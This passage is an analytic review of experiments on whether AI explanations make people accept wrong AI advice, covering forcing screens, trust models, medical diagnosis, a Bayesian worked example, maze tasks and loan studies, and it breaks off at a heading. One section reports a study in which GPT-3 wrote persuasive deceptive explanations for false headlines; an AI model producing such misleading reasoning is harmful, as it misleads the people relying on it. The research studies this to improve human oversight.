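The experiments with truly empty text can't show whether it leads people to accept more mistakes. The photocopier request, the salad and the maths exercises had no wrong answers, and the pension explanations came with answers that were always right. To test this, researchers would have to compare advice with no reason, an empty reason and a real reason in a task where a good share of the advice is wrong.

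## Whether people check the explanations they are given

People who follow wrong advice may have ignored the explanation, glanced at it, or read it closely and believed it. All three lead to the same wrong answer, so researchers can't tell them apart by measuring how often people follow advice. They have found other evidence by making people think before they accept advice, testing what people learn from explanations, recording which documents people open, and comparing doctors with people who have no medical training.

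### Making people think first

Doctors sometimes use a checklist or a deliberate pause to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Buçinca and colleagues call these methods cognitive forcing functions and built them into an AI system's interface to reduce overreliance on its advice.

In one experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates with one that had fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested swaps. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and four possible replacements, with the estimated cut in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour for each.

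The AI picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals. In the others, it missed the main source of carbohydrates, such as rice, and suggested replacing something with few carbohydrates, such as carrots. The explanation was therefore diagnostic, meaning that its content differed between correct and wrong advice in a way people could detect. To see the difference, a worker only had to compare the list of ingredients with the photograph.

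The ordinary screens showed the suggestion and the explanation at once, in one version with the AI's confidence when it was unsure. There were also three forcing screens:

- On demand: the suggestion stayed hidden until the worker clicked a button.
- Update: the worker answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- Wait: the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Each worker tried two conditions, one of which could be working without the AI. Each condition had 12 scored meals, and the AI was wrong about three. The table shows which ingredient workers removed from the meals that the AI got wrong.

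| | No AI | Ordinary screens | Forcing screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's wrong suggestion | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient | not applicable | 27% | 26% |

The forcing screens cut overreliance by 16 percentage points (p = 0.003), but workers still followed nearly half of the wrong suggestions. When the AI was wrong, workers using the forcing screens were 22 points less accurate than workers without an AI, and those using the ordinary screens were 41 points less accurate. When Buçinca and colleagues measured overreliance on the whole swap, including the choice of replacement, it fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

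Workers were no more accurate overall with the forcing screens, removing the right ingredient from 57% of meals compared with 56% on the ordinary screens. The published averages imply that they also rejected more correct suggestions, following roughly 67% of them compared with 72%. The gap between how often they followed correct and wrong advice still grew, from about 8 percentage points to about 19. Workers seem to have become warier of all suggestions and better at telling good ones from bad.

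It is less clear that they did this by checking the explanations. Someone who waits 30 seconds may notice the rice in the photograph and reject the suggestion without reading the explanation. No group saw suggestions without explanations, so the experiment also can't show whether the explanations increased overreliance.

### People who enjoy thinking

Workers found the forcing screens more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. In general, the workers who most trusted and liked the system did worst when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its design by user ratings might therefore pick one that makes the AI's mistakes harder to catch.

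Buçinca and colleagues also measured the workers' need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split them into a high half and a low half. In earlier research, people with a low need for cognition relied more on surface signs, such as whether the source was a celebrity. If explanations work as a surface sign, these people should follow wrong advice more often.

The low half followed the AI less often. On the ordinary screens, they followed 50% of its wrong suggestions, compared with 77% for the high half. But they found the right ingredient about as often (9% compared with 8%), because they more often chose a different wrong ingredient. They may have followed fewer wrong suggestions because they paid little attention to the AI, not because they checked its advice.

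The forcing screens reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% in the high half and from 50% to 37% in the low half, though the low half's fall could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that such designs mostly help people who already enjoy thinking, and warn that they could widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for this is mixed. With the forcing screens, the rate of finding the right ingredient rose significantly in both halves, from 8% to 29% in the high half and from 9% to 26% in the low half. Only the high half improved measurably on the whole swap, but the paper doesn't report a test of whether the two halves' gains differed.

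The half of participants with a higher need for cognition also trusted and liked the forcing screens less than the ordinary ones, while the other half rated both kinds about the same. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that people with a low need for cognition might accept stricter designs.

### Learning as a test of reading

People who work through an explanation should remember some of it. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) uses this idea in three experiments on nutrition decisions with a simulated AI. The experiments tested whether the AI's help improved people's decisions and whether people also learned about nutrition.

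| What people saw | Better decisions | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation before choosing | Yes | No |
| Recommendation and explanation after a first choice | Yes | No |
| Explanation only | Yes | Yes |

People learned from explanations shown without a recommendation, so the explanations must have contained something worth learning. People who also saw a recommendation could accept it without thinking through the explanation. Those who saw only the explanation had to use it to reach a decision, and Gajos and Mamykina think this made them engage with it more deeply.

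People did not learn from answering first either. The update screen in the meal experiment also asked for an answer first. This may reduce overreliance because people can compare their own answer with the AI's, even if they read the explanation no more carefully.

People who learn nothing from an explanation may still have read it, used it to judge one suggestion and then forgotten it. In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people did learn from useful explanations that came with the right answer. They were working through practice problems before a test, which probably gave them a reason to remember. In the nutrition experiments, people were making decisions, and any learning would have been a by-product.

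### Trust and responsibility

The competence-cue account also predicts that explanations make people think the AI is more competent, and that this belief leads them to accept wrong advice. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) examined both links in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, and added the possibility that people hand responsibility for the decision to an AI that explains itself, and so have less reason to check its answers.

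Researchers asked 200 online participants whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their first answer after seeing the AI's. Of the 200, 102 also saw how much the car's features had pushed the AI towards its answer. Nobody learned which answers were right. Afterwards, everyone rated how clearly they could see how the AI reached its answers (which the researchers call perceived transparency), how competent the AI was, and how far it was responsible for the outcome.

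Matschak and colleagues then fitted a path model, which estimates how strongly each measure is linked to the next while holding the others in the model constant. The strength of an indirect route is the product of the strengths of its links. The table shows the routes from perceived transparency to giving up a correct first answer for wrong advice.

| Route | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
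| Direct | | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| Total | | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and gave it equal responsibility, those who found it clearer adopted less wrong advice. But people who found it clearer also tended to trust it more and give it more responsibility, and both were associated with adopting more wrong advice, so on balance they adopted more of it. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can help people examine advice while also making them more willing to defer to it.

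The total link between finding the AI clear and switching to its correct advice was almost the same, at 0.174. People who found the AI clearer changed their answers to match it more often whether it was right or wrong, as we would expect if they were deferring to it.

### Why the path model doesn't show cause

Matschak and colleagues chose at random who saw explanations. They did not control how much people trusted the AI or how much responsibility they gave it, and measured both only after the 12 decisions. The links between these ratings and people's choices could therefore have other causes:

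- People who had already switched to the AI's answers several times might rate it as competent to justify having done so.
- People who know little about cars might both trust the AI more and switch more often.
- People who tend to choose high numbers on any scale would make the ratings rise and fall together. Perceived transparency and trust were closely related, with a correlation of 0.774.

The direct link between perceived transparency and adopting wrong advice is especially uncertain. Their simple correlation is positive (0.139). The link becomes negative only when the model holds trust and responsibility constant, and even then it is barely significant (p = 0.045). Holding them constant can also create a misleading link. Someone who finds the AI very clear but trusts it no more than average probably has another reason to doubt it, such as knowing a lot about cars, and that knowledge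 may have protected them from wrong advice.

To show that trust causes people to adopt wrong advice, researchers would have to change trust directly, for example by telling a random half of the participants that the AI had done well on earlier cars. They could test the effect of responsibility by telling a random half that they would have to justify their answers to someone.

Because explanations were randomly assigned, the experiment can test what they cause. Explanations made the AI seem clearer, but seeing them correlated only weakly with trust (0.097), responsibility (0.100) and adopting wrong advice (0.105). With 200 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that explanations made people trust the AI more or accept more of its mistakes.

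The mistakes were also artificial. The AI had been right about 98% of cars in testing, so Matschak and colleagues altered the data for some cars until the AI gave clearly wrong answers, and set its accuracy in the experiment at 50%. The rarer and subtler mistakes of an unaltered system may be harder to spot. In the experiment, participants on average gave up a right answer for wrong advice 1.0 times and a wrong answer for correct advice 0.6 times, so they would have done slightly better without the AI.

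### Who opens the evidence

In most of these experiments, people could check an explanation only against the case and what they already knew. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) also let people read the documents behind the AI's answer and recorded whether they opened them.

Their 208 participants saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims from sources such as fact-checking websites, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. The screen showed how certain the AI was and had two boxes that opened to show the evidence. One group saw only this, another also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third also read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants imagined they were going to publish the assessments and chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

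| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used correct verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

People with explanations were much less likely to open all the evidence, so many seem to have relied on the explanation instead. Warren and colleagues think the explanation often gave people enough information, alone or with one document. The groups did not differ measurably in how often they used the AI's verdicts (p = 0.16), whether the verdicts were right or wrong. But each group made fewer than 300 decisions about wrong verdicts, so the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

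Participants who trusted the AI more said they used its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less often (−0.29). This fits the idea that people trust the AI instead of checking its advice, but both correlations are weak, each accounting for less than a tenth of the variation. Reading the evidence may also lower trust, since people who read it could find mistakes. The explanations themselves had no measurable effect on trust.

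All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. People check far less when it takes more effort. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), in which people clicked on the links beside a language model's answers only 22–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues' documents were on the same page and took one click to open, and the task of publishing a verdict may have made checking seem more important.

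### Doctors, students and people without training

If people follow explained advice because they can't judge the reasons, knowing the subject should protect them from bad advice. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the *Nature Medicine* paper, describes in detail the skin-lesion experiment that DHInsights reported.

The experiment had 623 participants without medical training. For each of 12 pictures, they decided whether it showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. The table shows how its help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

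| What people saw with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| A heat map of the areas that affected the answer | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| A written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

There were only two possible answers, so these changes show how much more often people gave the AI's answer. Compared with confidence alone, the written explanations raised agreement with correct answers by 4.8 points and with wrong answers by 6.5 points. The extra loss in accuracy when the AI was wrong was statistically significant (p = 0.035). Given these effects, the written explanations improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

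The heat maps changed agreement by less than one point, whether the AI was right or wrong, so the mere presence of an explanation doesn't seem to account for the text's effect. Xu and colleagues think the text was more persuasive because it gave a complete story, while people had to work out for themselves what a heat map meant.

Three dermatologists scored the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over the heat maps and similar pictures was clearest among explanations with low scores. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a university news article, reports that people without training found vague or generic explanations more convincing. They evidently couldn't judge the medical quality of the text, but they may still have paid attention to it.

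In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma and explained that the mole's two halves didn't match. A careful person could check the picture, see that this was true, and become more confident in the wrong answer. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included invented signs of disease. More often, they included signs that were ambiguous or only partly present.

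The 153 primary care doctors gave up to three diagnoses for each picture, choosing from hundreds of skin diseases. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's answer alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the answer with a written explanation raised it by 17.7, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.27). When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy barely changed, and Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors resist wrong advice.

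This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because many cases of overreliance among the doctors could have gone unnoticed. Doctors who are right 11.5% of the time can't lose 21 percentage points, as the people without training did. Most of the doctors' own first diagnoses were also wrong, and a doctor who replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed wrong advice without any change in the accuracy score.

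Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, which makes a fairer comparison. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. A larger share were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as giving correct answers only when the AI was correct. But this measure mixes deference with lack of knowledge, because students who ignored the AI and didn't know the answers to the few cases it got wrong would also count as deferential.

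The doctors' resistance may also depend on when they see the advice. Among doctors who read written explanations, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when they saw its answer before making their own diagnosis. Doctors' knowledge may protect them more if they have already used it to form an opinion.

Other studies of doctors also have mixed results. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report both a benefit and a harm in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that doctors diagnosed cases 7.2% more accurately when a language model set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave no explanation (p = 0.04). They think the reasoning helped doctors find and correct the model's mistakes.

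### Careless readers and convinced readers

People notice at least some of the content of explanations. Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased people's reliance on a language model's wrong answers, but that inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce this overreliance. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants also said they had spotted mistakes in the AI's reasoning by reading its explanations.

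The clearest benefit of explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right. Explanations by experts raised this to 55.5%, and explanations by a language model raised it to 72.5%. People who saw the language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and avoided 47.5% of its mistakes, both the highest rates in the experiment. If the explanations had only made the AI seem more competent, they could have raised agreement with its correct answers, but they couldn't also have helped people catch its mistakes.

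Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit with the same kind of question, perhaps because their arguments for wrong answers were as well written as those for right ones. A language model's argument for a wrong answer may have a gap that readers can find, but people given the model's explanations still missed more than half of the mistakes.

The competence-cue account is right that many people don't work through explanations unless they have to. The meal and nutrition experiments support this, and Buçinca and colleagues' results fit the prediction that people follow wrong advice less often when they think harder. The comparison of doctors with students partly supports the prediction that knowledge protects people from wrong advice.

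The account has the least support for its claim that explanations make people believe the AI is more competent. Explanations did not measurably raise trust in the experiments by Matschak and colleagues or Warren and colleagues, or in Schemmer and colleagues' earlier experiment on hotel reviews. People who trust an AI more tend to follow it more, but these experiments show little sign that explanations create that trust. A narrower version of the account, in which explanations raise confidence only in the answers they accompany, could still be right, but it is hard to distinguish from people reading an explanation and finding it convincing.

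The results for people without medical training fit readers who were convinced by the explanations at least as well as readers who checked them carelessly. Heat maps hardly affected these people, but text describing visible features of the mole did. Making them think harder might not help as it helped the workers judging meals, because a second look at the mole would confirm that its halves were different, whereas a second look at a meal could reveal rice that the AI had missed.

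## Bias or reasonable inference

Someone who checks the picture and sees that the two halves of a mole don't match has some reason to take the AI's diagnosis of melanoma more seriously. They may not have reasoned badly, even if the mole turns out to be harmless.

Researchers often treat such mistakes as signs of a bias, a systematic error in thinking. Fok and Weld (2023) write in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations can increase trust in an AI whatever their quality, and that this reveals fallacies in human decision-making. They mainly blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. They also mention anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their own towards it.

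### The argument for a bias

Researchers seldom spell the argument out. It needs three premises:

1. Explanations make people accept more wrong advice.
2. The explanations gave them no good reason to be more confident in that advice.
3. People who reason well become more confident only when they have a good reason.

If all three are true, people who accept more wrong advice because of explanations are reasoning badly.

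Several experiments, including ones on beer reviews and melanoma pictures, support the claim that explanations make people accept more wrong advice, though others found no measurable change. Few people would dispute that confidence should rise only for a good reason. The weak point in the case for bias is the claim that the explanations gave people no such reason. The fact that people accepted wrong advice doesn't show this, because a good reason only has to turn up more often when an answer is right than when it is wrong. A positive result on a reliable medical test is a good reason to think that one is ill, even for the few healthy people who get one.

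### A worked example

Suppose a person is choosing between two answers and is 75% sure of their own. An AI they think is right 70% of the time recommends the other answer. Without other information, they should keep their own answer, because they have slightly more confidence in it.

The AI then shows an explanation that they find convincing. They believe that convincing explanations come with 90% of the AI's correct recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 recommendations, they would expect 70 to be correct, 63 of them with a convincing explanation, and 30 to be wrong, 18 of them with a convincing explanation. The chance that a recommendation with a convincing explanation is correct is therefore

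63 / (63 + 18) ≈ 0.78

Their confidence in the AI has risen from 70% to 78%, which is more than the 75% they have in their own answer, so they should switch. They should switch even when the advice is wrong, because they can't tell the 18 wrong recommendations from the 63 correct ones. An unconvincing explanation should make them much more doubtful, since only 7 of the 19 recommendations without a convincing explanation (37%) are correct.

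If convincing explanations came with 90% of correct recommendations and 90% of wrong ones, 63 of the 90 recommendations with convincing explanations would be correct. That is 70%, the same as before, so the person should keep their own answer.

The general rule is easiest to see with odds, which compare the chance of being right with the chance of being wrong:

new odds = old odds × (share of correct advice with a convincing explanation / share of wrong advice with one)

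In the example, the old odds are 70 to 30 and the ratio is 90/60, so the new odds are 3.5 to 1. The person's own answer has odds of 3 to 1. Following the AI becomes sensible once the ratio passes about 1.29, so if 90% of correct recommendations come with a convincing explanation, fewer than 70% of wrong ones must come with one.

Only one of the two answers is right, so they can't be 78% and 75% likely at once. If the person and the AI make their mistakes independently, the chance that the AI's answer is right is 44% without an explanation and 54% with a convincing one. Using these corrected chances leads to the same decision as comparing 78% with 75%.

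The table shows the results for 4,000 such cases. The person and the AI disagree in 1,600 of them, and the AI is right in 700 of these.

| Situation | Correct advice followed (out of 700) | Wrong advice followed (out of 900) | Accuracy over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations, so the person keeps their own answer | 0 | 0 | 75.0% |
| Convincing explanations with 90% of correct and 60% of wrong advice, and the person knows this | 630 | 540 | 77.3% |
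| Convincing explanations with 90% of both, but the person believes 90% and 60% | 630 | 810 | 70.5% |

When explanations are added, a person who knows how often convincing explanations come with wrong advice goes from following none of the 900 wrong recommendations to following 60% of them. The person is also right more often than they were alone, and more often than the AI, so an experimenter who measured only overreliance would wrongly conclude that the explanations had done great harm. The person's belief moved by only eight percentage points, so a small change in confidence can produce a large change in behaviour.

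A person with the mistaken belief reasons in the same way but loses 4.5 points of accuracy. A mistaken belief about how well the explanations distinguish right advice from wrong therefore shows that something has gone wrong, but accepting more wrong advice doesn't by itself show a bias.

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt develop a similar model in general form in *Beyond the Black Box*. One number sets how informative the explanations are. At its lowest value, a rational person forms the same belief whichever explanation they see. As the number rises, the beliefs they would form from different explanations differ steadily more.

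### What a reason is worth as evidence

In ordinary life, people who can give reasons often know more. If one colleague says the last train leaves at 11:40, and another says it leaves at 11:10 because the timetable changed on Sunday, most people would believe the second, who seems to have looked it up. Teachers ask pupils to show their working partly because a pupil who guessed usually can't. People could learn from a lifetime of such experience that convincing reasons come with right answers more often than with wrong ones.

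This experience is a poor guide to a system that can produce a reason for any answer. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, completed both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for the same headlines. For a false headline about an event supposedly announced by Planned Parenthood, the deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour and named a city on its route. A colleague who named the city would probably have read about the tour, but a language model can supply such a detail whether or not the tour exists.

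Danry and colleagues analysed answers from 1,192 Americans, about half of whom judged news headlines and the rest trivia statements. Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then change the rating. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also read an explanation. The table shows the researchers' regression estimates of how wrong verdicts changed belief in the headlines.

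| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations increased the effect of a wrong verdict by a little over 40%, for both true and false headlines. This is firm evidence that explanations can make people accept wrong advice more often.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance. The difference may simply arise because people who already lean towards the truth have little to change when an honest explanation agrees with them. If it did hold for AI advice in general, a convincing explanation would be a sign that the advice was wrong, and a well-informed person should trust the AI less after reading one.

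Danry and colleagues told participants only at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive. Participants who expected an ordinary fact-checking tool were mistaken about the tool, but this doesn't show that they weighed its explanations badly. They also responded to what the explanations said. Deceptive explanations for false headlines persuaded people less when the explanation, even if true, would not have shown that the headline was true (p = 0.02). For true headlines, the corresponding difference could be due to chance. People who trusted the AI more gave more weight to wrong verdicts presented without explanations, but trust did not measurably increase the additional effect of explanations. It probably would have if explanations worked by making the AI seem competent.

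The explanations were also better than a language model's typical output, because the researchers chose them from several versions and checked them by hand. The checks missed an error in one trivia item, which counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats the explanation that it is painted orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The results above are for headlines only, so they don't include this item.

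*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people who could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves. High-school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly answered hard science and maths questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI was right on four of the eight questions each person saw.

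| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The text the AI produced while working on the problem | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that an argument for the answer persuades people without informing them. Their figures don't clearly show this. People accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones by 16 points with the argument and by 6 points without it. If this 10-point difference is real, the arguments helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people, so chance could easily produce a difference that large.

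DeepSeek R1 answered the questions, and another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards. Unlike a pupil's working, which shows something about how the pupil reached the answer, these arguments could show only how well a second system could defend R1's answers.

The evidence of a real error in people's reasoning is better when the explanation itself pointed to the AI's mistake. In three of the four apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see the model's weights had a reason to distrust its price for the apartment with three bathrooms, yet they corrected it less than people who couldn't see the weights. A mistaken belief about how often explanations come with correct advice doesn't explain that result, although people may not have noticed the problem.

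### The cost of checking

Even someone who doubts that explanations are good evidence may accept an AI's answer because checking it takes too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. On this view, overreliance is a choice that changes with the circumstances, not an unavoidable feature of how people think.

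They believe that earlier experiments found no benefit because the explanations saved people no work. Reading an argument about a law school question, for example, takes about as much effort as working through the question. If the task were much harder but the explanation no harder to check, people should check more often and accept fewer of the AI's mistakes.

Five studies with 731 online participants tested this. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and some participants also saw the path to it drawn on the maze. In the main studies the AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilots. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so participants who saw the path could find the mistake by tracing it.

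| What the researchers varied | Participants | Effect on acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze (10, 25 or 50 squares along each side), and whether people saw the path | 340 | The path reduced it in the largest mazes, but made no measurable difference in the others |
| Whether the path was drawn or written out in words such as "left, up, right" | 340, half of them from the first study | Higher with written paths, in middle-sized and large mazes |
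| How obvious the drawn path made the mistake | 286, of whom 31 were new | Lowest when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer | 114 | Lower with the 50-cent bonus |

Vasconcelos and colleagues report these effects as coefficients from a statistical model, which show an effect's direction more clearly than its size. The estimate for the drawn path was 1.74 in the largest mazes (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76) and 0.92 in the middle-sized mazes (−0.31 to 2.08). The second interval includes zero, so the path may have had no effect in the middle-sized mazes. The estimate for the bonus was 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46).

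None of the people who saw the blue path accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw it. The researchers stated hypotheses in advance for the other studies but not for that one. In the first study, each person also saw only about three wrong suggestions in the largest mazes.

A rough calculation shows why the bonus might matter. Participants earned $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. Someone who always accepts the AI's answer is right 80% of the time, so checking can raise their chance of being right by at most 20 percentage points. With a bonus of 1 cent, checking is worth at most 0.2 cents, or about half a second of their time, so it would make little sense to trace a path through a large maze. With a bonus of 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents, or 30 seconds.

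In the fifth study, 76 people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with the path as well for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the smaller sum after each choice to estimate how much each person valued the path. People gave up about 17 more credits for the path in middle-sized mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than a written one. They valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work.

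These results are good evidence that people respond to effort and benefits, and that explanations can reduce overreliance even when the interface doesn't force people to think first. But they don't fully defend people's reasoning. If an explanation is too much trouble to check, the cost-benefit account predicts that people will accept wrong advice as often as they would without an explanation, not more often. If they accept it more often, the explanation must also be influencing them, whether they read it as evidence or just respond to its presence.

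The maze studies showed no sign of such an increase. People who saw written paths, which were hard to use, accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no path. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this to mean that the mere presence of written paths did not increase trust. But they had tried to keep trust out of the experiment, for example by giving no accuracy figure and no feedback during the main task, so a small effect on trust could have been hard to see.

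Mazes also suit explanations well, because a path shows whether the AI's suggestion works, whereas highlighted words in a book review show only which words affected the label. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say future work should test how far their theory applies to such highlights.

### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Fok and Weld base their theory on this difference. They argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Some problems in computing, such as a large sudoku, are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. Fok and Weld think explanations work well for tasks like this, because the AI can do the search and the person only has to check the result.

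Small changes to a task can make an explanation much less useful. If people have to decide which of three exits is nearest, a drawn path to one doesn't help much, because another might be closer. Fok and Weld expect that people would benefit from seeing the shortest paths to all three, but they haven't tested this.

Most explanations in AI experiments show which features influenced the model's output, and Fok and Weld argue that these can fail in two ways. The AI can give a believable reason for a wrong answer, so the person sees nothing wrong. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and the person may then wrongly reject the answer or have to solve the problem from scratch, which saves no time. People can't check some answers when they make the decision, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime.

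Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They find that explanations clearly raised people's accuracy above both their unaided level and the AI's only when they let people verify the AI's answer, as they did for mazes and quiz questions. This pattern fits their theory, but they judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. A stricter test would have independent judges time how long it takes to verify each answer, with and without the explanation, before the main experiment.

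The claim is also too strong if verifying means establishing that a particular answer is right. In the worked example, the person can't verify any answer, yet explanations that are convincing for 90% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice raise their accuracy to 77.3%, above their own 75% and the AI's 70%. Fok and Weld allow for degrees of verification, so they could count this as weak verification. Their practical point still holds, because to help, explanations must differ between right and wrong answers in a way people can detect.

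### Judging the outcome or the strategy

Fok and Weld also distinguish two ways of judging whether someone relied on an AI appropriately. Outcome-graded reliance, the usual definition, depends on whether the advice turned out to be right. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person followed whichever was more likely to be right, the AI or themselves.

Like Guo and colleagues, Fok and Weld think that outcome grading can make a sensible policy look wrong. In one of their examples, an AI predicts that two people with identical loan applications will both repay. One repays and the other doesn't. Under outcome grading, following the AI is appropriate for the first applicant and inappropriate for the second, although nobody could have told them apart.

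Good outcome-graded reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let people see at once whether it is right. Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, accepts the AI's correct answers and does the rest unaided:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

Blake does the same but, without the AI, is right only 50% of the time, and so scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, yet their accuracy differs by 27 percentage points.

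In the worked example, the person who knows how diagnostic the explanations are follows 540 pieces of wrong advice, which is a bad outcome, but their strategy is the best possible. The person with the mistaken belief is harder to judge, because the AI was more likely to be right by their own estimate but not by the true frequencies.

Strategy grading therefore requires deciding whose expectations count and what information people may use to form them. Fok and Weld discuss several kinds of information. People might use only the AI's past record, or also the details of the case, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. They might know that the AI makes mistakes mainly with one kind of answer, and check only those. Or they might use the explanation, which Fok and Weld think seldom adds anything unless it lets people verify the answer. Someone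 who has seen a new AI answer ten questions won't form very accurate expectations in any of these ways, and a test of their reasoning should take this into account.

### People who undervalue explanations

Many participants in one study chose not to see an AI's explanations, which would be surprising if people simply had a weakness for them. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for real loans of $10,000 and could see an AI's predictions of who would fail to repay. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary, *Explanations on Mute*, roughly 80% chose to see the predictions, but only about 45% chose to see explanations when they could.

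Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were the most likely to want the prediction, and they avoided explanations more than others did, especially when the explanations might involve race or gender. This difference almost disappeared when the information included no demographic details. Chan considers this avoidance wilful ignorance, since an explanation could show these participants that the profitable choice was unfair.

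A second experiment removed the question of fairness. Participants predicted whether one applicant had repaid a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, and said how much they would pay for an explanation naming the main reason for the label. The applicant had been out of work for two years. Chan then told participants that the applicant had spent this time on an accredited training programme and had not been dismissed. In the AI's training data, people with such gaps had usually lost their jobs.

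This news should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants needed it to know whether the label rested on a false assumption. They should discount the label if the explanation named the gap as the main reason, but not if it named something else. Yet the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose only when Chan took them through this logic, by 23.7%.

The registered plan for this experiment, *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), also included groups who would see the explanation only after making their prediction. The explanation couldn't help them by then, so the amount they paid for it would measure their curiosity. The plan was for 1,000 participants, 250 in each group.

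Chan calls the mistake a failure of contingent reasoning, which means working out what one would conclude from each possible outcome. Judging an explanation as evidence takes the same kind of reasoning, because the reader has to ask whether an equally convincing explanation would have appeared if the answer had been wrong. People who don't ask this could easily overrate a persuasive argument, just as Chan's participants underrated a useful explanation. This connection is only a hypothesis, because Chan did not test how people respond to persuasive arguments for wrong answers. If it is right, people overrate some explanations and underrate others because they have trouble judging what an explanation is worth, not because they have a general fondness for explanations.

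### An experiment to separate bias from inference

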